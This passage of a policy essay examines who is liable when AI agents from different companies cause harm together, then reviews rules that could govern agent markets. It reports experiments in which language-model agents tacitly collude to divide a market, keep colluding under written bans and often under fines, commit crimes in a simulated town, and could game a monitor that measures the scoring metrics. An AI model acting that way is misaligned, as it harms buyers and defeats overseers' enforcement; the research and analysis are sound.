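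The maker of a finished product is normally liable for its parts, but Srinivasan notes that the law assumes someone chose those parts in advance. Here, X's assistant rather than X chose Y's agent, at run time. A court would therefore also have to decide whether X "assembled" a product that includes software from Y and Z.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and victims don't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the product when it judges whether the product is defective. A company therefore couldn't defend its AI assistant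 by showing only that it worked safely alone.

However, the directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component only if the manufacturer added it, or authorised or consented to its addition. It is unclear whether X consents to Y's agent by releasing an assistant that finds its own partners. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. This covers the burnt kitchen but not an overpriced washing machine or higher petrol bills.

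### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts, rejected it for AI in a statement on English law published in July 2026, although it seems to suit an assistant that acts on X's behalf. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT reasoned that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable, and that an AI system is not a legal person. X could still be vicariously liable for an employee who set up the assistant carelessly.

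Even treating agents as employees wouldn't solve the problem. Y's agent would work for Y, and a company is not usually liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. Srinivasan adds that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and no such principal exists when agents from different companies choose each other.

Some organisations owe a duty that they can't pass to anyone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust is liable to a patient harmed by a defect in the tool, even if the defect is the developer's fault. The trust could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*. The same reasoning should apply if the hospital's agent passes a scan to an agent the hospital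 doesn't know about. This works well for open chains because the patient needs to identify only the hospital. But English law recognises few such duties, mainly towards patients, employees and people near dangerous work, so an online shopper is unlikely to benefit.

### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the user has to show that a company owed a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. The case against Y is the simplest, since anyone can foresee that removing a fire warning could lead to a fire. Z passed the warning on and probably did nothing wrong.

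The case against X depends on whether it should have checked the recall list. One test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that checking the list costs 2 cents per purchase, and that without the check one purchase in 100,000 leads to a fire that causes €20,000 of damage. The expected harm is then 20 cents per purchase, so by this test X was careless not to check.

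X could not escape liability by arguing that its assistant acted independently. The UKJT compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose actions usually don't break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. X might have a better defence if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. This defence matters particularly for harm that arises from interaction, because tests of one agent can miss it. But it weakens as evidence about such failures accumulates. Google has published an explanation of how retries can crash a service, so a developer would struggle to claim that such a crash was hard to predict. The claim would be more plausible if a group of agents settled on a biased convention.

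Proof may be difficult if Y kept no log of the handoff. According to Mandagere, English courts can read the victim's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. The UKJT suggests doing this when a developer should have recorded an agent's inputs and didn't. Herbosch proposes awarding the victim damages for a lost chance, an approach borrowed from medical malpractice cases. If there is a 40% chance that a more carefully built agent would have kept the fire warning, Y would pay 40% of €20,000, or €8,000.

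### Joint wrongdoing

If X and Y were both negligent, the user doesn't need to work out how much of the fire each one caused. Under joint and several liability, the user can make either one pay the full €20,000, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. This rule suits a chain of companies well. Srinivasan's main objection is that in practice, without a record of each handoff, the user may be unable to show which agents contributed.

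Better records might not help drivers bring a claim against the German petrol stations, because the stations may all have acted legally. Joint liability determines who pays for a wrong that several parties committed, but it doesn't make lawful conduct unlawful.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence when the systems of three companies interact. The most natural reading is that all three lose it. But X could still argue that Y's agent caused the fire, because that defence blames another company rather than the AI's autonomy. The law also doesn't create strict liability, as Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation* notes, so the user would still have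 to prove a case against at least one of the companies.

### When removing any one agent changes nothing

Suppose 100 agents with different owners place orders with the same small shop within the same second. The shop's system crashes if more than 60 agents order in that time, and the crash costs the shop €100,000.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act (the "but for" test). As with the overloaded power grid in the previous section, no single agent's order counts as a cause under this test, because the other 99 would have crashed the system anyway.

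The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. Here the test works as follows:

1. Take any one of the agents, and group it with 60 of the others.
2. These 61 orders are enough to crash the system.
3. Remove the chosen agent's order. The remaining 60 are not enough.
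4. The chosen agent was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so its order was a cause.

The same reasoning applies to each agent, so all 100 orders were causes of the crash. An agent that placed no order would not count as a cause, because it doesn't belong to any such set.

The UK Supreme Court used a similar example in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). Insurers argued that they didn't have to cover a business's pandemic losses because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the infections near that business. The judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary, yet it seems right to call each one a cause. The court treated each infection the same way. But the case was about the meaning of insurance policies, so it doesn't settle how negligence law would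 treat 100 agents.

The UKJT's statement comes closer. According to the statement, there is no reason in principle why English courts couldn't apply the material contribution rule to AI. Under that rule, a wrongdoer can be liable for contributing to a harm even if the harm would have happened without its contribution. According to Mandagere, the rule applies only if the harm would not have happened without all the wrongdoers together. If 50 of the 100 owners were negligent, removing their orders would leave 50, which the system could handle, so the 50 owners could be liable. If only 30 were negligent, the other 70 orders would have crashed the system anyway, and the shop's claim would fail. At least 40 owners would have to be negligent for the rule to apply. The NESS test has no such minimum, because a negligent owner's order can be grouped with 60 others, even if those others weren't negligent.

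#### Was it careless to act?

To hold the owners liable in negligence, the shop would have to show carelessness as well as causation. The same problem seems to arise here, because an owner could say there was no reason to restrain an agent if restraining it alone would have changed nothing.

But owners have to decide before they know what the other agents will do. Suppose each of the other 99 agents orders with a probability of 60%, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly 60 of them order, so that one more order causes the crash, is

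C(99, 60) × 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4³⁹ ≈ 8.1%,

where C(99, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 agents out of 99. One more order therefore adds about €8,100 of expected damage, even if hindsight shows that it made no difference. An owner who knew of this risk and could have delayed the order at little cost was careless by Learned Hand's test. Most owners would not know, however, because only the shop can see how many orders it receives and how many it can handle.

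If all 100 agents run on the same model and respond to the same price cut, they will tend to order at the same time, so one owner's restraint matters much less. The model's developer might then be a better defendant, because the system would have stayed up without the agents running on its model. But the shop would still have to prove that the model was defective or the developer careless.

### When courts trace only some of the harm

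Liability is also supposed to prevent harm by making it unprofitable. Suppose an agent's act earns its deployer $10 and costs other people $30. If victims could always trace the act and recover their losses, the deployer would lose $20 by allowing it.

If victims can trace only 20% of such acts, the deployer's expected liability is 0.2 × $30 = $6. It still gains $4 on average, so it has no financial reason to stop. One solution is to divide the damages by the chance of being traced, which here raises them from $30 to $150. The deployer pays this in one case out of five, so its expected liability is again $30. Damages of just over $50 would make this act unprofitable, but with the full $150 the deployer bears the whole cost of its decisions. An act that earns $40 and costs others $30 would still be worthwhile.

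Multiplying damages has a precedent in US antitrust law, which triples them, but it works poorly against a deployer with little money. If a deployer can pay only $40 before going bankrupt, its expected liability can't exceed $8, whatever the court awards. This is one of the main arguments for compulsory insurance.

A fixed multiplier also punishes good record-keeping. Suppose victims can trace 80% of a deployer's harmful acts because it keeps good logs. With fivefold damages, it expects to pay $120 for each $30 of harm, while a deployer that keeps no logs expects to pay $30. A fair multiplier for the first deployer would be 1.25. Courts could encourage logging by reserving high multipliers for companies that failed to keep records, but they would then need a standard for what a company should record.

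Making the act easier to trace may be simpler. With ordinary damages of $30, it stops being profitable once victims can trace it more than a third of the time. Agent identity and handoff records could therefore greatly affect behaviour even if they are far from complete.

### Ways to divide the bill

Srinivasan asks lawmakers to specify who pays for harm when agents from different developers combine without human authorisation. Srinivasan suggests joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent, which divides up the task and delegates it. Insurance and compensation funds are other options.

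| Rule | Who pays | Who bears the main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Any wrongdoer, up to the full loss | Wealthy companies that victims can identify |
| Proportional liability | Each wrongdoer, for its own share | The victim, if some wrongdoers are missing or bankrupt |
| Market-share liability | Each supplier, according to its share of the market | Large suppliers, including careful ones |
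| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | That developer, unless it shows that others were responsible | Makers of general assistants |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Deployers, through their premiums |
| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays into the fund | Careful participants, who subsidise careless ones |

Suppose a court finds X 20% responsible for the kitchen fire and Y 80%, but Y is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the user gets the full €20,000 from X. Under proportional liability, X pays €4,000 and the user loses €16,000. Proportional liability seems fairer to X. Joint and several liability seems fairer to the user, and it also gives X a reason to avoid partners that have no money or insurance, which is useful where no central party vets agents.

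Britain has tried both rules. In *Fairchild* (2002), its highest court allowed workers with an asbestos cancer to sue employers who had increased their risk, even though nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the court decided that each employer should pay only its share. Parliament restored full liability for this cancer the same year, because many employers and their insurers no longer existed, so victims would have gone partly uncompensated. The UKJT thinks courts might draw on *Fairchild* when it is scientifically impossible to work out what an AI system would otherwise have done.

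Proportional liability works especially badly for the shop that 100 agents crashed. If the owners share the loss equally, each owes €1,000, which may be less than the cost of suing them. If the shop can't trace 40 of the owners, it can recover at most €60,000. With joint liability, the shop could sue one wealthy owner for the full loss, but that owner, whose agent placed only one order, would then have to pursue up to 99 others to recover their shares.

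Market-share liability is designed for cases where nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. California's Supreme Court introduced it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a drug had harmed the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. Decades later, the daughters could not identify the manufacturer, so each manufacturer in the case became liable in proportion to its share of the market. This was reasonable because the manufacturers had all made the same drug. But AI agents vary in how dangerous they are, and the developer of a popular, carefully built agent would pay more than the developer of a dangerous one with few users. Open ecosystems also lack reliable market-share figures, because download counts don't show how much people use a tool.

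A presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer would give the user one company to sue. In the fire case, that would be X, whose assistant found Y's agent. X could rebut the presumption by showing that Y had removed the warning, so X would have a reason to keep records and to choose partners that do the same. But Y's agent also chose Z's tool, which makes it an orchestrator for part of the task, so a statute would have to specify how far up the chain the presumption goes. The presumption would not apply in the shop case, which has no orchestrator because the 100 agents acted separately.

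#### Insurance and its exclusions

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a deployer without assets could still pay, as it does for drivers. But it would work only if insurers were willing to sell cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose policy includes such a clause might not discover until after an accident that its agent isn't covered.

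Insurers have good reason to be cautious about collective behaviour, because many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a €10,000 loss. The average total is €1 million a year, or €100 per agent. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed €1.3 million. If all the agents run on one model and fail together once in a century, the average is still €1 million a year, but the losses in the year they fail are €100 million. An insurer that priced each agent separately could go bankrupt when all its customers claim at once. It could respond by limiting how many agents it covers on any one model, or by charging more for the most common models, which would also encourage customers to use a wider range of models.

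Some deployers would ignore the requirement to insure. UK motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraceable drivers, and agent insurers could do the same. Insured deployers would then pay for the harm caused by uninsured ones, so the scheme would become expensive if most agents stayed outside it.

A no-fault fund goes further, because victims have to show only that they suffered a covered kind of harm. The US compensates people for certain vaccine injuries this way, using a small tax on each dose. A similar fund, financed by a levy on agents' payments, could compensate the shop without anyone having to find the 100 owners. It could also cover harm that involved no wrongdoing, which none of the fault-based rules can do. But it would be weak at deterring harm if every agent paid the same levy, because a careful deployer would pay as much as a careless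 one. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for research on combining different approaches to liability. One sensible combination would let victims recover from a fund first and then let the fund sue any wrongdoer it can identify.

#### Small developers and powerful ones

Z may be a volunteer who earns nothing from the free tool they published. Under joint and several liability, Z could lose everything over a small mistake if X and Y could not pay. Many US states reduce this risk by imposing full liability only on defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a set threshold. Compulsory insurance could be even worse for volunteers, because a €500 annual premium is trivial for a bank but enough to make a hobbyist give up.

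The EU directive deals with this by excluding free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead. This works well when there is such a company, but if a hobbyist's self-hosted agent uses Z's free tool, the victim may have nobody to sue under the directive.

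Contracts can also shift liability onto small companies. The law firm Penningtons expects companies in an AI supply chain to keep dividing risk mainly by contract (*AI liability enters the real world*). But contracts tend to favour the stronger party. A UK parliamentary committee concluded in September 2026 that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute makes the same complaint and proposes strict liability for the developers of the most powerful systems if they cause catastrophic harm (*Strict liability model bill one pager*, 2026). Contracts can't divide the risk between X and Z, which have never dealt with each other.

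The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would instead move liability toward developers. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Foreign developers would have to name a representative in the US who can receive lawsuits before deploying their systems there (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). This would help victims of a foreign company's agent, but it would do little about an anonymous developer who puts a tool in a public registry, unless the registry checked for a representative.

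### A proof that responsibility cannot always be divided

A mathematical argument from April 2026 seems to imply that the search for a fair division will sometimes fail. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model a group of people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow from one member to another wherever the first influences the second. For each type of outcome, every member gets a share of responsibility. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

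- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome in advance, based on its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the network has a feedback cycle that includes both people and AI agents. For example, a user instructs X's assistant, which instructs Y's agent, which shows the user some options, and the user then changes the instructions. C_min is the smallest such cycle, and |C_min| is the number of people and AI agents in it, which is 3 in this example.

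The theorem also needs a measure of the AI agents' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1: how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let L be the lowest product among the AI agents in such cycles. The proof then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the smallest cycle do. By attributability, nobody else can have a share in them.
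2. No member of the cycle can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − L, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from everyone else.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each share is at most 1 − L, so all the shares together are at most |C_min| × (1 − L).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if |C_min| × (1 − L) is less than 1, which is the case whenever L > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

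For a cycle of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Suppose both AI agents act outside approval 90% of the time and their beliefs are 80% independent, so that L = 0.72. Each member can then have at most 28% of the responsibility. The three shares total at most 84%, so at least 16% is assigned to nobody. If the user and X's assistant also exchange messages directly, the smallest cycle has only two members, the threshold falls to 0.5, and at least 44% is unassigned.

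The second step is doubtful, because an outcome can be easy to foresee even when the actions that lead to it are not. If an agent picks a seller at random and 19 out of 20 sellers offer only refurbished machines, we can't predict which seller it will pick, but we can be 95% confident that the machine will be refurbished. That confidence comes from the overall probability of the outcome. A bound in the appendix to *The Accountability Horizon* starts from this probability, but the final result omits it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, all of which behaved as predicted. They acknowledge that this shows the model is consistent but not that it describes deployed agents.

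#### Does the theorem rule out shared liability?

Even if every step of the proof is correct, the theorem rules out only schemes that divide responsibility among individuals within the limits of what each could foresee. Joint and several liability doesn't divide responsibility this way. If X and Y are both liable for the whole fire, each has a 100% share and the total is 200%, although the user can collect the money only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need.

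They also consider changing the axioms. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, but pooling the members' foresight only raises its threshold. Treating the members as a group therefore helps only if the scheme stops requiring each member's share to match its own causal role.

The foreseeability bound also limits liability much more than the law does. A driver who glances at a phone may have only a one in 10,000 chance of hitting someone, but still has to pay for all the damage if it happens. Negligence requires only that the harm was foreseeable, even if it was unlikely. English courts divide damages among wrongdoers according to what is just and equitable, and no rule limits a wrongdoer's share to the probability of the harm. Strict liability, insurance and no-fault funds don't depend on foresight.

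The theorem understates the practical problem in one respect, because it allows AI agents to have shares and an AI agent can't pay. In the cycle of three, if L is 0.5, the theorem no longer prevents a complete division, but the user's share is at most 50% and the rest goes to software. A court would have to transfer that part to X and Y, even if neither could have foreseen the outcome. Employers already pay for their employees' unforeseen mistakes, so a legislature could make deployers do the same for agents.

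Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that audits can't restore accountability unless the audits reduce autonomy. This follows from their definitions, because a log read afterwards doesn't change what anyone could have predicted beforehand. But a victim's usual difficulty is finding out what happened, and a log helps a great deal with that.

### Could the group itself be responsible?

The law holds companies and states responsible as groups, and they can have goals and make decisions that are not simply those of their members. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems resemble them in this respect and might one day qualify as responsible agents too.

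A group can make a decision that most of its members would reject. For example, three agents must decide whether to buy a machine, and the rule is to buy it only if it is both cheap and safe. The first agent thinks it is both, the second thinks it is cheap but unsafe, and the third thinks it is safe but expensive. Only the first would buy it. But if the agents vote on each question separately, they decide by two to one that the machine is cheap and by two to one that it is safe, so the group buys it. The voting procedure explains this decision better than any member's judgement does, so if the machine catches fire, it would be reasonable to ask who designed the procedure.

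Holding the group itself responsible is much harder in an open ecosystem. A company has lasting goals, procedures for making decisions, and money to pay damages. The 100 agents that crashed the shop share none of these, and the chain of X, Y and Z breaks up as soon as the purchase is complete. Treating such a group as a legal person would let the victim sue it, but the group would have no money to pay damages.

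List's practical proposal avoids this problem by having regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. The second condition doesn't require any theory of machine responsibility. An insurance policy or a guarantee from the deployer could meet it, and an agent's counterparties could check for either before dealing with the agent.

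### Can existing law cope?

The UKJT believes that English law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Its statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). The statement isn't binding, but courts have often cited the UKJT's earlier ones, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Herbosch thinks American law can also deal with harm from AI, with some adjustments. Herbosch argues that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm and can spread the cost through their prices, while users should be liable for risks they understood and ignored. This view applies only to present-day agents, and Herbosch accepts that faster progress may require larger reforms.

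The Trump administration also prefers lawsuits to new rules. The law professor Gabriel Weil is less confident in lawsuits. He warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). One reason is that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acts by itself. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

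These views conflict less than they seem to. A law that requires intent may not establish liability when OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, but a court can still consider under negligence law whether OpenAI secured its test environment properly. Hugging Face also had a wealthy, identifiable defendant, which many victims in an open ecosystem will not have.

Two bills from autumn 2026 would fill some of the gaps in the US. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers' liability would depend on whether they had placed reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out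 AI liability proposal*), and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability could cover some harms that involve no carelessness, but a victim would still have to connect the harm to a particular developer, which is difficult when 100 agents run on a dozen models.

Europe has moved more slowly. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a proven fault had caused the victim's harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents. Without it, national law decides most cases that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, including those over purely financial losses. A House of Commons committee partly disagreed with the UKJT's optimism in November, when it listed liability and redress among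 ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

The optimists are probably right about a chain like that of X, Y and Z, because one company removed a fire warning and the law has several ways to make it or its partners pay. When harm comes from many lawful acts, existing law mostly leaves the loss with whoever suffers it. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver delays the others a little, but someone who misses a flight can't sue the other drivers. Cities deal with congestion through tolls, traffic lights and limits on who may enter, which work before the harm occurs and don't require anyone to be at fault.

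## Can enforced rules change how agents behave together?

The operator of a place where agents interact can set rules there without knowing how the agents work. It can decide who gets in, what they pay, how fast they can act, what happens if they break a rule, and when to halt all activity. Such rules could address harm that results from the combined effect of many lawful acts.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose rules of all five types:

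| Type | Example | What the operator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | An agent needs a verified owner, and a deposit before it takes on high-stakes tasks | Keep other agents out |
| Price | An agent pays more to add text to a shared database if the text repeats what is already there | Measure the burden on others |
| Limit | Agents that take up too much computing power get a fixed quota | Add up what each group of agents uses |
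| Sanction | An agent that acts maliciously or negligently loses its deposit | Establish what happened |
| Halt | Trading slows or stops after a sudden jump in transactions | See the whole market and control access to it |

Prices are best suited to harm that involves no wrongdoing. For example, the shop whose system crashes when more than 60 agents order in the same second could charge €1 extra for every order after the 50th in any second. An agent that can wait a moment would avoid the charge, and the shop wouldn't need to find out who owns the agent or whether anyone was careless.

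Sanctions are harder to run because the operator has to detect breaches and impose penalties severe enough to deter them. The most direct test of sanctions against collusion between language-model agents used a simulated market.

### How two firms can collude without talking

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Suppose two firms can each make two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total number of units of that product the two firms make. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40.

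| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price of A | Price of B | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 47 A, 27 B | 27 A, 47 B | $63 | $63 | $1,444 | $1,444 |
| They divide the market | 60 A | 60 B | $70 | $70 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Firm 1 breaks the arrangement | 60 A, 20 B | 60 B | $70 | $60 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

The figures for competition are rounded. When the firms compete, each makes the amounts that earn it the most given what the other makes. If each gives up one product instead, both earn more and buyers pay $70 rather than $63. Either firm could earn even more for one round by breaking the arrangement, but the other would probably retaliate in the next, so the arrangement can last without any agreement.

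In 2024, Lin and colleagues put agents running older GPT models in a market like this one. The agents could not message each other. When the firms had opposite costs, they quickly divided the market in all ten reported runs.

### The Institutional AI experiment

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same kind of market to compare a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. Each agent ran one firm, saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for later rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, which makes 90 runs per regime:

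- **Ungoverned:** the agents tried to maximise profit, and no rule restricted them.
- **Constitutional:** the agents' prompts also included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. It warned that someone might monitor them, but nobody enforced it. (This differs from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models on written principles.)
- **Institutional:** one program, the Oracle, looked for signs of collusion in the market data. Another, the Controller, applied a published ladder of penalties.

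Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally to suspension, during which the firm could produce nothing. A firm could regain good standing by behaving well for several rounds. The Controller never changed a production decision directly. Each round, both agents read a notice giving their own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

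#### How the researchers scored collusion

The score combines two measures of market division. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) shows how far one firm dominates a product. It is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so with two firms it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) shows how far a firm specialises. It is the standard deviation of the firm's output across the products, divided by its average output per product.

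Some specialisation is normal when firms have different costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculated how far each measure exceeded its value under competition:

excess = (observed value − competitive value) / competitive value.

In the example above, dividing the market raises HHI from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86, and CV from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 2.67. Runs scored from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run scored 4 if its HHI excess was above 0.8, if its CV excess was above 1.5, or if it had a combination of somewhat lower values. The example would score 4 on either measure.

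#### What happened

| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs that scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs that scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the mean score in all six pairings.

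Reading the enforced rules was not enough to make the agents obey them. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. Almost a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Agents under the enforced rules also got new feedback every round, including advice to diversify across products, while agents under the written ban kept reading the same text. A fourth regime with the feedback but no fines would have separated the two effects.

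The Oracle also monitored the same measures that the researchers used for scoring, so an agent could in principle improve its score by making a little more of its second product while keeping prices high. Total profit per run did fall, from about $79,800 to $66,800, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

### Why the result needs a controller that sees everything

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which collusion stops paying:

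pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the authority detects and punishes collusion, S is the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444 = $356 a round. A fine of 35% of the colluding firm's profit is $630, which is enough if the authority catches every case but not if it catches half. Even a fine of the full $1,800 is too small once the authority catches fewer than about one case in five.

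The Controller had nearly ideal conditions. It had access to both firms' output in every round and deducted fines directly from their profits. The firms could not leave the market, return under another name or sell somewhere else. In an open ecosystem an agent can do all three, and no one can observe or fine every agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a marketplace whose operator sees every sale, but weak evidence about agents that deal with each other across the open internet. It also involved only two firms, whereas a real operator may have to find a few colluding agents among thousands.

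In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) list three capabilities an authority needs: monitoring, adjudication (deciding whether someone broke a rule) and enforcement. Open ecosystems have partial monitoring and enforcement, such as a payment network's fraud filter, but nobody has the authority to adjudicate for everyone. In the German petrol market, an authority would also have needed the legal power to penalise stations that had probably broken no law.

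When an operator can't fine an agent's owner, the usual sanction is to exclude the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests restricting an agent's access to the network and removing it for longer after repeated violations. However, Pierucci and colleagues warn that an aggressive agent may decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension.

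### Blocking an act compared with punishing it

Fines also fail if an agent doesn't care about them. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town in which ten agents running a Grok model could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch, intimidate and commit arson. The table gives totals for five runs under each regime.

| Regime | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
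|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, with proof uncertain | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with proof certain | 260 | 9 |
| Software blocks the crime | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes. Its profile included an instruction to stir up conflict, and it treated reports against it as more conflict rather than as a reason to stop. The other agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions existed, which suggests that sanctions can restrain agents that have no particular wish to offend. But agents reported only 54 of the 527 crimes under the two sanction regimes, so few crimes led to a penalty. After Hyland-Wood and colleagues made reporting easier, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was still one hour of game time.

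No crimes occurred under blocking because the software refused the commands for them. This works when a forbidden act has a recognisable form, as a punch does in this town. Market division has no such form, since making 60 units of A and none of B is an ordinary business decision. An operator could block it only by limiting each firm's share of a product, which would also restrict firms that had won their customers fairly.

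A marketplace can sometimes redesign a transaction so that cheating is impossible. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 agents bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering anything in return. It compared eight arrangements, including reputation scores, contracts, a court and a system in which agents paid to punish cheats. The best was mediation, in which a neutral program carried out both halves of a trade if the agents handed it over. Ng and Shen then designed hostile agents to attack this arrangement. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not stop trade.

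Leaving punishment to the agents themselves looks less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting players punish one another, which raises cooperation among people, did not raise it among language-model agents of any size tested. In some models, agents that contributed more to the group received more punishment. Several of these models were small, so stronger ones might do better, but an operator should probably not count on agents to police one another.

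### Sandbox economies

The experiments above took place in closed worlds. To have the same control over agents that do real business, someone would have to build a market with a boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. Such an economy can be intentional (designed) or emergent (unplanned), and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable.

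A fully sealed sandbox would be useless outside research, because a user's assistant couldn't buy a real washing machine there. With a fully permeable boundary, the agents would take part in the human economy, and a crash among them could spread to everyone else. The DeepMind team expects a permeable boundary to emerge by default. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on what everyone does. If one marketplace separates its agents' trades from ordinary payments and ten others don't, most of the risk remains.

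Giving agents their own currency can make the boundary less permeable. Suppose users buy credits for their agents, and the operator converts no more than €1 million of credits back into euros each day. If a fault creates €50 million of false profits within an hour, at most €1 million can leave that day, which gives people time to investigate. But honest users also have to wait for their money. If they fear a crisis, they may all try to withdraw at once, as in a bank run.

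#### Markets that contain groups of agents

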